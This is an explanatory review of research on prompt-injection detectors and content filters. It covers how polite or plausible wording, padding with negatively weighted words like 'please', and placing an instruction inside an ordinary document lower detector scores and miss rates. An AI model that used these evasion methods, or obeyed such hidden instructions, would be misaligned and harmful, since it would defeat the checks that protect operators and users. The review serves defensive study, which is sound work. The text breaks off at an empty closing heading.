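# How polite and plausible wording affects the detection of prompt injection

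## What detectors and content filters do, and what framing means

Language models in email assistants, coding tools, customer-service bots and browsers read a lot of text that neither the operator nor the user wrote or checked. Some of that text contains instructions. A *prompt injection* is text that gets a language model to follow an instruction its operator or user did not authorise. Many applications therefore use a *detector*, a component that scores incoming text for signs of prompt injection before the model acts on it. The model behind the detector is called the *protected model*, and any check around a model is called a *guardrail*.

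The best-known injections bluntly order the model to forget its earlier instructions and do something else. But an attacker can also write politely, use the flat style of routine office messages, or give a believable reason for the request. A detector that has learned to recognise bluntness rather than unauthorised instructions could miss such attacks. Separately, the same wording could make the protected model more or less likely to obey. These two effects are easy to confuse, partly because researchers report both as "attack success".

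### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers build injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) divide what a model receives into three parts: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message, and data such as retrieved documents, emails, web pages and tool outputs. The model should follow the first two and treat the data as material to work on. An injection is *direct* when the attacker types it into the user's message and *indirect* when it is in the data.

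*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example of prompt injection. An operator builds a summarising bot whose prompt asks for a concise summary of the passage that follows. The application adds the passage, here the opening of the American Declaration of Independence, to the end of that prompt and sends the whole string to the model. Someone has added a line to the passage telling the model to print one fixed word instead, and the bot prints only that word. The injection works because nothing in the string reliably marks where the operator's instruction ends and the passage begins. It is direct if the user typed the extra line, and indirect if the line came in a document the user merely wanted summarised.

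A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to make a model produce content its developer has trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding the instructions of an application or a user. The two can overlap, since a line hidden in a web page may ask for forbidden content. But a line that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection and not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. However it is worded, a forbidden request typed into a model with no system prompt isn't an injection, since there are no application or user instructions for it to override.

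Researchers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues treat everything typed into a plain chatbot as free of injection, because users are unlikely to attack themselves and there is no application prompt to subvert. Damianakis and Psounis count an end user who tries to override a chatbot's system prompt as an attacker. A detector trained under one convention can score poorly when tested under the other, so comparing miss rates requires checking how each study labelled its messages.

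### How a detector reaches a verdict

Detection is one of several defences against prompt injection. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which proposes its own monitor, lists detection alongside prevention, in which the defender cleans the incoming text or trains the model to resist injected instructions. Other defences check the action the model is about to take.

**Keyword rules.** The simplest detectors compare the text with a list of patterns, usually regular expressions (templates for strings of characters). Each pattern has a severity, and the tool combines the matches into a verdict. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, writes that rules are fast and highly precise on known attack phrases but miss paraphrases. Munirathinam maintains an open-source detector and tested it on three public attack sets with only its rules switched on. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly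 override earlier instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler indirect injections that lack the override keywords. A developer's tests of their own tool deserve some suspicion, though these results are unfavorable to it.

A developer builds a **fine-tuned text classifier** by taking a pretrained language model, usually a small one, and adjusting its weights until its output separates examples labelled as attacks from those labelled as harmless (Jacob and colleagues used 20,000 examples). The trained classifier converts each new text to numbers, passes them through its layers and returns a score between 0 and 1. The developer doesn't specify which features should count, so the classifier relies on whatever separated the training examples, which may include how a text is worded as well as what it means. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates fifteen released detectors, most of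 which are fine-tuned classifiers. They range from classifiers built on DeBERTa-v3, a compact Microsoft model, to a generative classifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI's models belong to the older group. According to Munirathinam, classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do but flag many legitimate questions about attacks.

**LLM judges.** An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text is an attack and write out a verdict. It needs no special training because the prompt describes the task. The prompt can also include more than the suspect text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* gave a judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked it whether the output was trying to steer the assistant towards anything beyond that request.

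That is close to the definition of an injection, but most classifiers have much less to work from. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for these detectors, treats as standard a detector that receives a single string, keeps no record of earlier ones and gets no feedback from the model. Whether an instruction is authorised depends on who gave it and what the user wanted. A single string often does not settle that, which leaves the detector with only the wording as evidence. A judge requires an extra model call, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, gives that overhead as the reason several groups have turned to smaller models.

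A **probe** works on a language model's internals instead of the text. As the model processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe computes a score from one layer's activations, using a simple formula fitted to labelled examples. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) takes activations from layer 24, compresses them to fewer dimensions, rescales them and computes a weighted sum. Because the model produces the activations anyway, no second model has to run.

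The researchers compared the probe with an off-the-shelf text classifier on *hard negatives*, harmless examples that resemble attacks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The probe reached 0.993 and the classifier 0.709. The comparison probably favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it themselves. When they optimised text against the probe's score, the share of attacks it caught (with 5% of harmless messages flagged) fell from 100% to about 48%. Related detectors measure attention, the weights that govern how much each part of the input influences the rest, because an injected instruction can shift those weights away from the original task.

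In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all of these kinds on the same 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs.

| Kind of detector | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Time for all 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and structural rules | 65.1% | 26.7% | 0.1 s |
| Logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) | 25.5% | 44.1% | 10 s |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier | 23.1% | 32.8% | 9 s |
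| Attention-based probe | 6.7% | 70.3% | 24 s |
| Hidden-state probe | 54.9% | 33.8% | 27 s |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o) | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately stocked the set with difficult attacks on agents, so these rates do not describe ordinary traffic. Reading one column alone is also misleading. The attention-based probe, for example, missed the fewest attacks, but only because it flagged most inputs, harmless ones included. The judge was far more accurate than the rest but thousands of times slower than the rules. GPT-5.1, a newer model, did somewhat worse as the judge than GPT-4o, missing 16.9% of attacks and flagging 7.2% of harmless inputs.

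### Content filters

A *content filter* scores text for harmful subject matter, while an injection detector looks for unauthorised instructions on any subject, so either can flag text that the other passes. Jacob and colleagues explicitly count toxic or rule-breaking text as benign for their detector unless it also contains an injection. Conversely, the line that made the summarising bot print one word contains nothing that a content filter should flag. A content filter that passes a polite injection on an innocent subject has worked correctly, and counting that as a miss shows only that the filter was the wrong tool for detecting injections.

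The distinction between prompt-injection detectors and content filters is unclear in both products and the studies that test them. Shire and Kim group Meta's Prompt Guard 2 with broad-safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful content, while *Passing the Test You Trained On* lists it as a prompt-injection detector.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most detectors give each message a *score*. The application blocks a message or sends it for review if its score is at or above a *threshold* set by the operator. The *false-negative rate*, or *miss rate*, is the share of real attacks the detector passes as safe. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate.

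Jacob and colleagues show the tradeoff between missed attacks and false positives in Meta's first Prompt Guard. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks in their benchmark and flagged 2.9% of the harmless messages. To bring false positives down to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, where it caught 12.8% of the same attacks, so the miss rate rose from 77% to 87%. A miss rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-positive rate, and an experiment on wording has to keep the threshold fixed while varying the wording.

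Thresholds also don't transfer from one detector to another. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times, varying only the random seed, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

Suppose that 100,000 messages reach an application and 100 of them are attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages. If its miss rate is 30%, it catches 70 attacks and lets 30 through, so roughly one flagged message in fifteen is an attack. If the attackers then change their wording and the miss rate rises to 60%, 60 attacks get through instead of 30. An operator who watches only the number of flagged messages will hardly notice, because the total falls from 1,069 to 1,039.

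This is the base-rate problem: attacks are rare, so false alarms outnumber catches even when the false-positive rate looks small. Jacob and colleagues therefore work backwards. They choose a false-positive rate that an operator could live with and then find the threshold that produces it. Their largest detector caught 94.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 65.3% at 0.1%. Applied to the 100,000 messages, the stricter setting would cut the false alarms from 999 to about 100 and raise the missed attacks from about 5 to about 35. (They set the thresholds on their test data, which they concede was the wrong choice, so the rates may be a little generous.)

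The same problem makes AUROC less useful to a defender, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. In the same tests, the first Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than a rival, InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765). But at a false-positive rate of 1%, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of the attacks and Prompt Guard caught 12.8%.

### Tone and framing

*Tone* is the way a message words a given request, which may be polite, neutral, urgent or commanding. *Framing* is the context a message gives for its request, such as a claimed role, a permission or an ordinary task. Adding "please" changes the tone, while saying that a manager has approved the request changes the framing, because the message now makes a claim that could be true or false.

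PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, holds the attacker's request fixed and sorts injections by which other part of the text the attacker has altered. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques, and an attack can belong to several classes. The table gives the share of attack templates in each class for 4,663 templates from thirteen research benchmarks and for a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by live defences.

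| Class | What the attacker alters | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role the model acts in | 14% | 4% |
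| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

Tone and framing each span more than one of these classes. Tone includes plain commands and emphasis, which PIAtlas files under instruction manipulation, and emotional appeals and urgency, which it files under social engineering. Framing includes pretexts and claims of authority or consent (social engineering), requests embedded in the user's own task (instruction manipulation), and personas (scenario framing). The "scenario framing" class is thus much narrower than framing in the sense used here.

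Urgency can come from tone or from a claim about the world. Brisk, pressing wording changes only the tone, but an experimenter who adds an invented deadline changes both.

Plain courtesy is not among the 34 techniques. The nearest entries are flattery, which praises the model, and euphemism, which swaps harsh words for softer ones, but a polite request may do neither. Under the taxonomy's rules, a plain command with "please" in front would presumably still count as a plain command, so the shares in the table cannot show how common polite attacks are. The omission also does not mean that courtesy has no effect on detectors, because Damianakis and Psounis include a technique only if it acts on the model that follows the instruction. They exclude text that works only on a human reader or a separate detector. Their list therefore consists mostly of ways to influence the protected model, with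 obfuscation as a partial exception.

The contest column is still suggestive, because people who faced working defences gave the model a reason to comply more than twice as often as the benchmark writers did. But the column records attempts whether or not they worked, and only about 2% of distinct submissions across this contest and a second one achieved their aim. A language model assigned the labels, and its class labels agreed closely with those that one of the two researchers assigned by hand to 300 records (an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement).

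### Passing the detector and getting the model to comply

An attack on an application with a detector has to get through two stages. The chance that it works is

P(attack works) = P(it passes the detector) × P(the model complies, given that it passed).

The first factor is the miss rate. The second is the *compliance rate*, which here means the share of missed attacks that the protected model carries out.

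Suppose, with invented compliance figures, that the detector misses 30% of the 100 attacks from before and the model complies with half of those, so 15 attacks work. If softer wording doubles the miss rate to 60% and compliance stays at 50%, 30 attacks work. But softer wording may also make it less clear to the model that the text is an instruction. If compliance drops to 20%, 12 attacks work, fewer than at the start, although the detector misses twice as many. Rewording could also double the number of successful attacks without changing the miss rate, by raising compliance.

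Detector studies usually measure only whether an attack gets past the detector. Shire and Kim count such an attack as successful, but they state that this does not imply the model carries it out. They also object to benchmarks that report only the end result, because those figures combine the detector's errors with the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues define their "attack-success rate" as the number of attacks the detector missed divided by the total number of attacks, so it does not measure the share of attacks that did harm.

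Studies of the protected model have the opposite gap. They use no detector, so they measure compliance over all the attacks, including those a detector would have stopped. Multiplying that compliance rate by a miss rate from another study is unreliable, because the attacks that pass the detector may be ones the model is especially likely to ignore or to obey. Suppose a detector passes half of a set of attacks and the model, tested alone, complies with half of the same set. The share that both passes the detector and gets the model to comply could be anything from none to 50%. Multiplying gives 25%, which is correct only if passing and complying are unrelated. To find the real share, an experimenter has to record whether each attack passes the detector and whether the model complies with it.

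## What detectors learn about polite and ordinary words

A trained classifier relies on whatever distinguished the attacks from the harmless messages in its training data, which can include politeness as well as meaning. If the harmless examples are full of polite phrases and the attacks are full of orders, politeness counts as evidence that a message is safe, whatever the message asks for. This is easiest to see in the simplest classifiers, where each word has its own weight and anyone who has the model can read it.

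### How "please" can earn a negative weight

Logistic regression, one of these simple classifiers, turns a text into a list of numbers, often one for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is called the *logit*:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ records how much word i occurs in the text, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. A second formula converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1:

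score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Words with positive weights push the score towards "attack", and those with negative weights towards "harmless".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a logit of 1.2. Its score is 0.77, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. If someone adds two polite words, each with a weight of −0.9, the logit falls to 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6 and the score to 0.35. The detector then passes the message, even though the request is the same.

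The same two words lower the score much less when an attack already scores high. A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.98. Subtracting 1.8 leaves a logit of 2.2 and a score of 0.90, still far above the threshold. So even a detector that has learned to treat courtesy as a sign of harmless text will miss only those polite attacks that were already fairly close to the threshold.

The weights come from the examples. Training adjusts them until the labelled attacks score as near to 1, and the harmless messages as near to 0, as the model can manage. Take an invented training set of 1,000 harmless messages and 1,000 attacks, in which "please" occurs in 400 of the harmless messages and 50 of the attacks. Among messages with the word, the odds of an attack are 50 to 400. Among the rest, they are 950 to 600. If "please" were the only feature, its weight would be the natural logarithm of the ratio between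 those odds:

w = ln[(50/400) / (950/600)] ≈ −2.5

If 400 of the attacks had also contained "please", the ratio would be 1 and the weight 0. The weight therefore reflects the examples the developer collected, and it is little evidence of how attackers write unless the collected attacks resemble real ones.

In a model with thousands of words, each word's weight reflects what it adds given all the others, so a word can't be judged by its frequency alone. A polite rewrite also tends to replace commands, which probably have positive weights, as well as adding words. A polite attack could then score lower mainly because the commands are gone, with "please" contributing little. An experiment that only adds courteous words cannot detect the effect of removing commands.

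### Why training sets make such shortcuts easy

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in training but has little to do with the task. Detectors can easily learn shortcuts from public collections of attacks and harmless prompts, because so many of these collections contain only one kind of text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text, about 105,000 samples in all. Six of the datasets contained only malicious text and five contained only harmless text, including emails from the Enron corporation. In that mixture, any feature that identifies a text as Enron email also identifies it as harmless. These features could easily include the greetings and polite requests common in office email.

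The datasets were easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from, using features extracted from a language model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time. He then took the 50 features with the largest weights in his attack detector for Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, and retrained the detector repeatedly, leaving out a different dataset each time. Fourteen of the 50 features (28%) lost at least half their weight or switched sign in at least one of these runs. For Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, the share was 44%. The choice of one-half as the cut-off is a judgment call, and other cut-offs give shares from 14% to 56% for Llama.

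Shortcuts are therefore common, but that doesn't show that they cause detectors to fail on unfamiliar data, and Fomin explicitly declines to claim that they do. When he removed the 14 features, the detector's performance hardly changed, because other features carried overlapping information. His examples of shortcuts include email formatting and code patterns, and he doesn't identify any of them as politeness.

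### The one direct finding on "please"

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) report the only direct evidence found so far on the word. They built a detector for email assistants that combines word-based linear classifiers with rules and with checks on what the user asked for. Their main text classifier gives weights to at most 30,000 single words and pairs of adjacent words.

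They then added harmless text to attacks and measured *recall*, the share of attacks the detector catches (100% minus the miss rate). Adding random harmless emails did not reduce recall, and adding the harmless emails that the detector scored as least risky had only a modest effect. Repeating the words with the most negative weights before or after the attack did reduce recall at the detector's strict threshold, which they had set to keep false positives low. Those words included "please" and ordinary words such as "design" and "minutes".

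The difference probably arises because an ordinary email contains some words that raise the score and others that lower it, so their effects largely cancel. A hand-picked list contains only words that lower the score. To pick them, an attacker has to know the detector's weights, and an outsider usually doesn't.

So the detector had learned a shortcut in which "please" lowered its estimate of risk, although the word has no bearing on whether an email contains an unauthorised instruction. It is less clear how much the word mattered, because Hashmi and colleagues give no figure for the drop in recall. They also tested "please" only together with the other words, so a list without it might have reduced recall just as much.

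The negative weight on "please" does not show that an ordinary polite rewrite defeats the detector. Someone who writes politely uses "please" once or twice, in a sentence. The main text classifier also weighs word pairs, so "please" and the word after it form a separate feature, which could have a positive weight even though "please" alone has a negative one. Repetition also has a limited effect, because the classifier counts a word that occurs n times as 1 + ln n, so ten occurrences weigh about 3.3 times as much as one.

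The finding is even weaker evidence about other kinds of detector. Hashmi and colleagues compare their detector with five pretrained neural classifiers and with GPT-4.1-mini as an LLM judge, but they report the padding test only for their own. A neural classifier processes words in context and has no fixed weight for "please" that an attacker could look up. It may well have learned something similar in a less visible form, but that would have to be tested separately.

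The same experiments include a second, quantified sign of learned shortcuts. Hashmi and colleagues took 500 attacks from LLMail-Inject, the email contest, and replaced the target address, the tool name and the word "confirmation", all strings peculiar to that contest. Recall fell from 82.4% to 55.4% for a version of the detector that used only text features and rules, but only from 92.8% to 91.6% for a version that also compared the email with the user's request. The text-only version had evidently relied on details of one contest. This is much stronger evidence that wording matters than the padding test, although it doesn't concern politeness.

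### Whether larger models learn similar shortcuts

The best evidence on larger models comes from content filters. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested how filters respond to *explicitness*, meaning how directly a request states its aim. The harmful requests had the same intent but were worded at three levels, from indirect to blunt, and the filters flagged more of them as the wording grew blunter. Explicitness differs from politeness, since a blunt request can still say "please", but a filter could mistake either kind of wording for a sign of intent.

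Karne investigated what was happening inside one filter, Qwen3Guard, by altering its activations without changing the text. He calculated the average difference in activations between the blunt and indirect versions of half the requests, then added it to the activations for indirect requests from the other half, using only those that the protected model answers. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a random change of the same size left the share at 26%.

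Because the difference between blunt and indirect harmful requests might contain information about harm, Karne recalculated it from harmless requests written at the same three levels. Adding this version raised the flag rate to 96%, so bluntness learned from harmless text was enough to change the verdict. Karne calls the result consistent with his explanation but does not call it proof, because he altered only one filter in one way.

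He also created shortcuts through training, which is the closest thing to a test of the mechanism in a modern classifier. He fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels, with ordinary prompts as the harmless examples. The share of harmless requests in indirect wording that it flagged rose from 0.6% to 16%. Indirect wording had mostly appeared under the "unsafe" label, so the filter treated it as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels lowered the rate to 1.1%.

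The error can also run the other way. Karne fine-tuned another copy on the harmful requests in their original wording, and it caught 42% of the indirect requests that the protected model answers. He then added 1,350 harmless prompts that mention sensitive subjects, most of them phrased indirectly, and the next copy caught only 4%, because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. A detector that learned the same thing about polite wording would fail in the way described at the start of this section. Developers' actual training sets may or may not be lopsided enough in courtesy to cause this, but a developer can check fairly easily by counting how often polite phrases occur under each label.

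### The "Politeness Exploit"

In *The Politeness Exploit*, Bhatnagar (2026) names the idea that friendly wording gets past safeguards. The work is a technical disclosure on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site without peer review where people publish descriptions of inventions, usually so that nobody else can patent them.

Bhatnagar claims that excessive politeness, deference, thanks and rapport-building can "measurably increase" how readily the protected model produces borderline or policy-sensitive output. He also claims that such wording often stays below the thresholds of existing guardrails. The abstract cites "emerging evidence" but gives no measurements, names no model or detector, and describes no experiment, so it provides very little support for either claim. Both are reasonable hypotheses, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

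Most of the disclosure's abstract describes a proposed monitor that would score a message's tone, look for signs that the model is complying because of that tone, and consider other risk indicators. Such a monitor could learn the opposite shortcut and treat courtesy as suspicious, in which case it would mostly flag polite users with nothing to hide. Karne's filter made the same mistake with indirect wording after one-sided training. The monitor would need a published false-positive rate on ordinary polite messages before anyone could sensibly use it.

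### Studies that vary politeness alone

There appears to be no published experiment that changes only the politeness of a prompt injection and records whether a detector flags it, though a small study may exist, since this literature is new and scattered. The experiment wouldn't be difficult. It needs a detector with a fixed threshold and a set of attacks and a set of harmless messages, each written in polite, neutral and curt versions. The harmless messages would show whether the detector flags fewer polite messages of every kind or misses only the polite attacks, which would call for a different remedy.

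The closest studies do not show how politeness affects detection. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) tests eleven styles, including a polite, formal one, but it measures only whether models comply and uses no detector. Persuasion experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School matched each persuasive prompt with a control of similar tone, so they do not isolate the effect of politeness.

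Much more research has examined whether tone changes the quality of a model's answers, and the results disagree. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones. Accuracy was 80.8% for the very polite versions and 84.8% for the very rude ones, a difference of only two questions out of 50. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports small effects for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, most of them not statistically significant, and warns that earlier work with only 50 questions had found quite different trends. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) used 570 questions and ten runs per tone, and measured GPT-4o's average accuracy at 88.7% with polite prompts and 88.6% with sycophantic ones.

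Other studies find larger effects, but not always in the same direction. *No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and found that polite prompts improved average response quality by up to 11%, but not consistently across models or languages. *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) found that coding models, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave their most correct answers to neutral prompts. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later study with the same short title as Dobariya and Kumar's, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone and worst with a neutral one, though the range was small. Tone may also affect output length. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that prompts without polite wording produced about 14 more output tokens (word fragments) on average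 than polite ones.

These results don't transfer easily to detection, because in these experiments the user is polite or rude to the model that answers the question. An LLM judge assesses the polite text under separate instructions from the operator, and a small classifier doesn't generate answers at all. A model could answer questions equally well whatever their tone and still underrate polite attacks when used as a judge.

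Papers on safeguards nonetheless cite the tone studies as background. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a content filter to reason before it gives a verdict, cites the 2025 study of GPT, Gemini and Llama as showing that politeness and tone "can measurably shift" outputs. That study found some sensitivity to tone in GPT and Llama but concluded that modern models are largely robust to it in typical use. It measured performance on questions and listed safety compliance as a topic for future work.

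## Experiments that keep the instruction and change its wording or setting

Nobody seems to have tested how politeness alone affects a detector, but researchers have tested two related changes: moving an unchanged instruction into an ordinary document, and rewording it as ordinary prose. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested both on released detectors. He also ran the attacks against live models, so his results cover both whether the detectors missed the attacks and whether the protected models complied.

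### The detectors, the threshold and the attacks

Biswas used three classifiers as their developers released them. ProtectAI-v2, from the security company Protect AI, is a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3. The others are the two versions of Prompt Guard 2, which have 86 million and 22 million parameters (86M and 22M below).

He set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a public collection of direct injections. He then used the same threshold for every other set of texts, as an operator who tuned the detector only once would. The thresholds were very low: 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the 86M model and 0.021 for the 22M model.

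The attacks included 263 direct injections from the same collection and 396 jailbreaks from another. For indirect injection, he took emails and tables from BIPIA, a Microsoft benchmark, and added one instruction to the end of each. Sixty of these instructions insert scams or misinformation. The other 150 are *hijacks*, which change how the model answers (for example, by making it reply in another language) but have no harmful subject matter. The benchmark also supplied 778 clean documents for measuring false positives.

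Biswas settled on this design after discarding three others. At first he scored the instructions on their own, although indirect injections arrive inside documents. Then he trained his own detector, which flagged nearly every document, including clean ones, because it had not been trained on any. Later he counted all of BIPIA's instructions as attacks, including requests to recommend a book or summarise a report, but decided that a detector is arguably right to pass those. Excluding these requests is debatable, because a harmless instruction can still be unauthorised, and a request for a book recommendation is not obviously more innocent than the translation requests he kept.

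| Detector | Direct attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmful instructions in documents missed | Hijacks in documents missed | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |

All three detectors caught most jailbreaks and missed most hijacks. Even before the wording or setting changed, they missed more than half of the direct attacks, which came from the same collection used to set their thresholds.

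The jailbreak results probably make the detectors look slightly better than they are. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists the same jailbreak collection among the model's training data, so ProtectAI-v2 may have been trained on many of these prompts. Fomin measured a 26.4% miss rate for ProtectAI-v2 on other jailbreak collections, at a different threshold. The 86M model missed only 1.0% of jailbreaks, but it also flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak set, far above the intended 1%. It is probably still good at detecting jailbreaks, since Meta, its developer, reports in the model description *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* that it catches 97.5% of them at a 1% false-positive rate on a private benchmark built from separate data.

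The detectors did worse on hijacks than their miss rates suggest. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of the clean documents but only 30.7% of those containing a hijack, so a flag from it was no evidence of an attack. Its AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than the 0.5 from guessing. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 did somewhat better, at 0.625 and 0.585.

Biswas also checked whether better thresholds would help. He reset each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the clean documents, about the best an operator could do while allowing few false alarms. The miss rate on hijacks rose to 99.3% for ProtectAI-v2, 96.0% for the 86M model and 100% for the 22M model. The original thresholds had caught some hijacks only by flagging too many clean documents.

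Fomin's tests support the same conclusion. Prompt Guard 2 missed 62.7% of the indirect injections in his collections and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, while ProtectAI-v2 missed 92% and flagged 4.2%. His collections include BIPIA, so this evidence is only partly independent, but they also include emails from the LLMail-Inject contest.

*Distribution shift* is the difference between the texts a detector was trained or tuned on and those it processes in use. The size of this difference does not predict what the detectors miss. Biswas trained a separate classifier to tell the direct attacks from each of the other sets, and it succeeded almost perfectly every time (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00). The jailbreaks were as easy to tell apart from the direct attacks as the hijacks were, yet the detectors caught most of the jailbreaks.

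The documents are a weak point of the study. They all come from one benchmark, most are very short, and the instruction is always at the end. Half of the inputs whose length Biswas measured had 19 tokens or fewer, including the injected instruction, which is about one sentence. Every instruction fell within the 512 tokens that the detectors can read, so this limit did not cause any misses. Miss rates could be quite different for long emails and web pages.

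### One instruction, alone and inside a document

Jailbreaks and hijacks differ in both the attack and its setting. To separate these effects, Biswas ran a two-by-two test in which detectors scored instructions with harmful or harmless wording, first alone and then inside a fixed set of documents. The table gives the mean scores.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
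|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

"Translate this" is an ordinary request from a user but an injection at the end of an email that the user only wanted summarised. A detector that recognised injections should therefore give an instruction a higher score inside a document than alone. The score was lower inside a document in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the 86M model's score for harmless wording rose only from 0.001 to 0.005. ProtectAI-v2's score for harmless wording fell to about a seventh of its value alone.

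Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content and not to the presence of an injected instruction. The table supports the claim about injected instructions better than the claim about harmful content. Only the 86M model clearly gave harmful wording higher scores in both settings. ProtectAI-v2, given the instructions alone, scored the harmless ones more than twice as high as the harmful ones, and the 22M model scored the two about equally.

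Comparisons of harmful and harmless wording are also hard to interpret, because the two groups contain different instructions. A scam and a translation request differ in content as well as wording. Comparing an instruction alone with the same instruction in a document is cleaner, since only the surroundings change.

Mean scores can also mislead because a few high values can pull them up. ProtectAI-v2's mean for harmless wording in documents, 0.070, is above its threshold of 0.028, although the detector missed 69.3% of the hijacks in the main test. So the table shows which way the scores moved, but not how many attacks the detectors missed. Biswas calls this test exploratory, meaning that he had not planned it before seeing his main results, and says it needs repeating on other detectors and data.

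Putting an instruction in a document also makes the text longer, and length alone could have lowered the scores. To test this, Biswas surrounded the harmless-sounding instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. With no filler, the two conditions were identical. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2 gave the instructions a mean score of 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding. Length cannot explain the drop in coherent text, because the same amount of padding raised the score.

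This is the strongest evidence in the study that an ordinary setting can hide an attack from a detector. The attacker need not be polite or change a word of the instruction. ProtectAI-v2 gives the whole text one score, and a coherent document presumably resembles the harmless examples the model learned from, so the document may outweigh the single sentence at its end. Biswas did not examine the model's internals to test this explanation. The effect is not universal. When Hashmi and colleagues added random harmless emails to attacks, their detector, which gives each word its own learned weight, caught as many as before.

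### Why Prompt Guard 2 fails differently

Prompt Guard 2 stayed near zero throughout the length test, with either kind of filler. It had barely reacted to the instruction before any filler was added, so coherent text could not make detection much worse.

Meta, its developer, largely intended this. According to Meta, Prompt Guard 2 flags a prompt only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or likely to succeed. The previous version had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it found the aim "too broad to be useful". A request to reply in another language, with no mention of earlier instructions, falls outside Prompt Guard 2's scope.

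So Prompt Guard 2 is working as designed when it lets a plainly worded hijack through, just as a content filter is when it lets through an injection on a harmless subject. An operator who relies on it to stop every injection is still exposed. The detector's 69.3% miss rate fairly reflects how little it protects against hijacks, but not how well it does the narrower job its developer gave it.

Meta's description also suggests a different explanation for the scores. If the model detects explicit attempts to override instructions, harmful content should not matter in itself, and instructions involving scams and misinformation may score higher because of something else in how they are written. The two-by-two test cannot separate these explanations, but the test with text addressed to a judge, described below, suggests that commands matter a great deal.

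### Harmless documents and content filters

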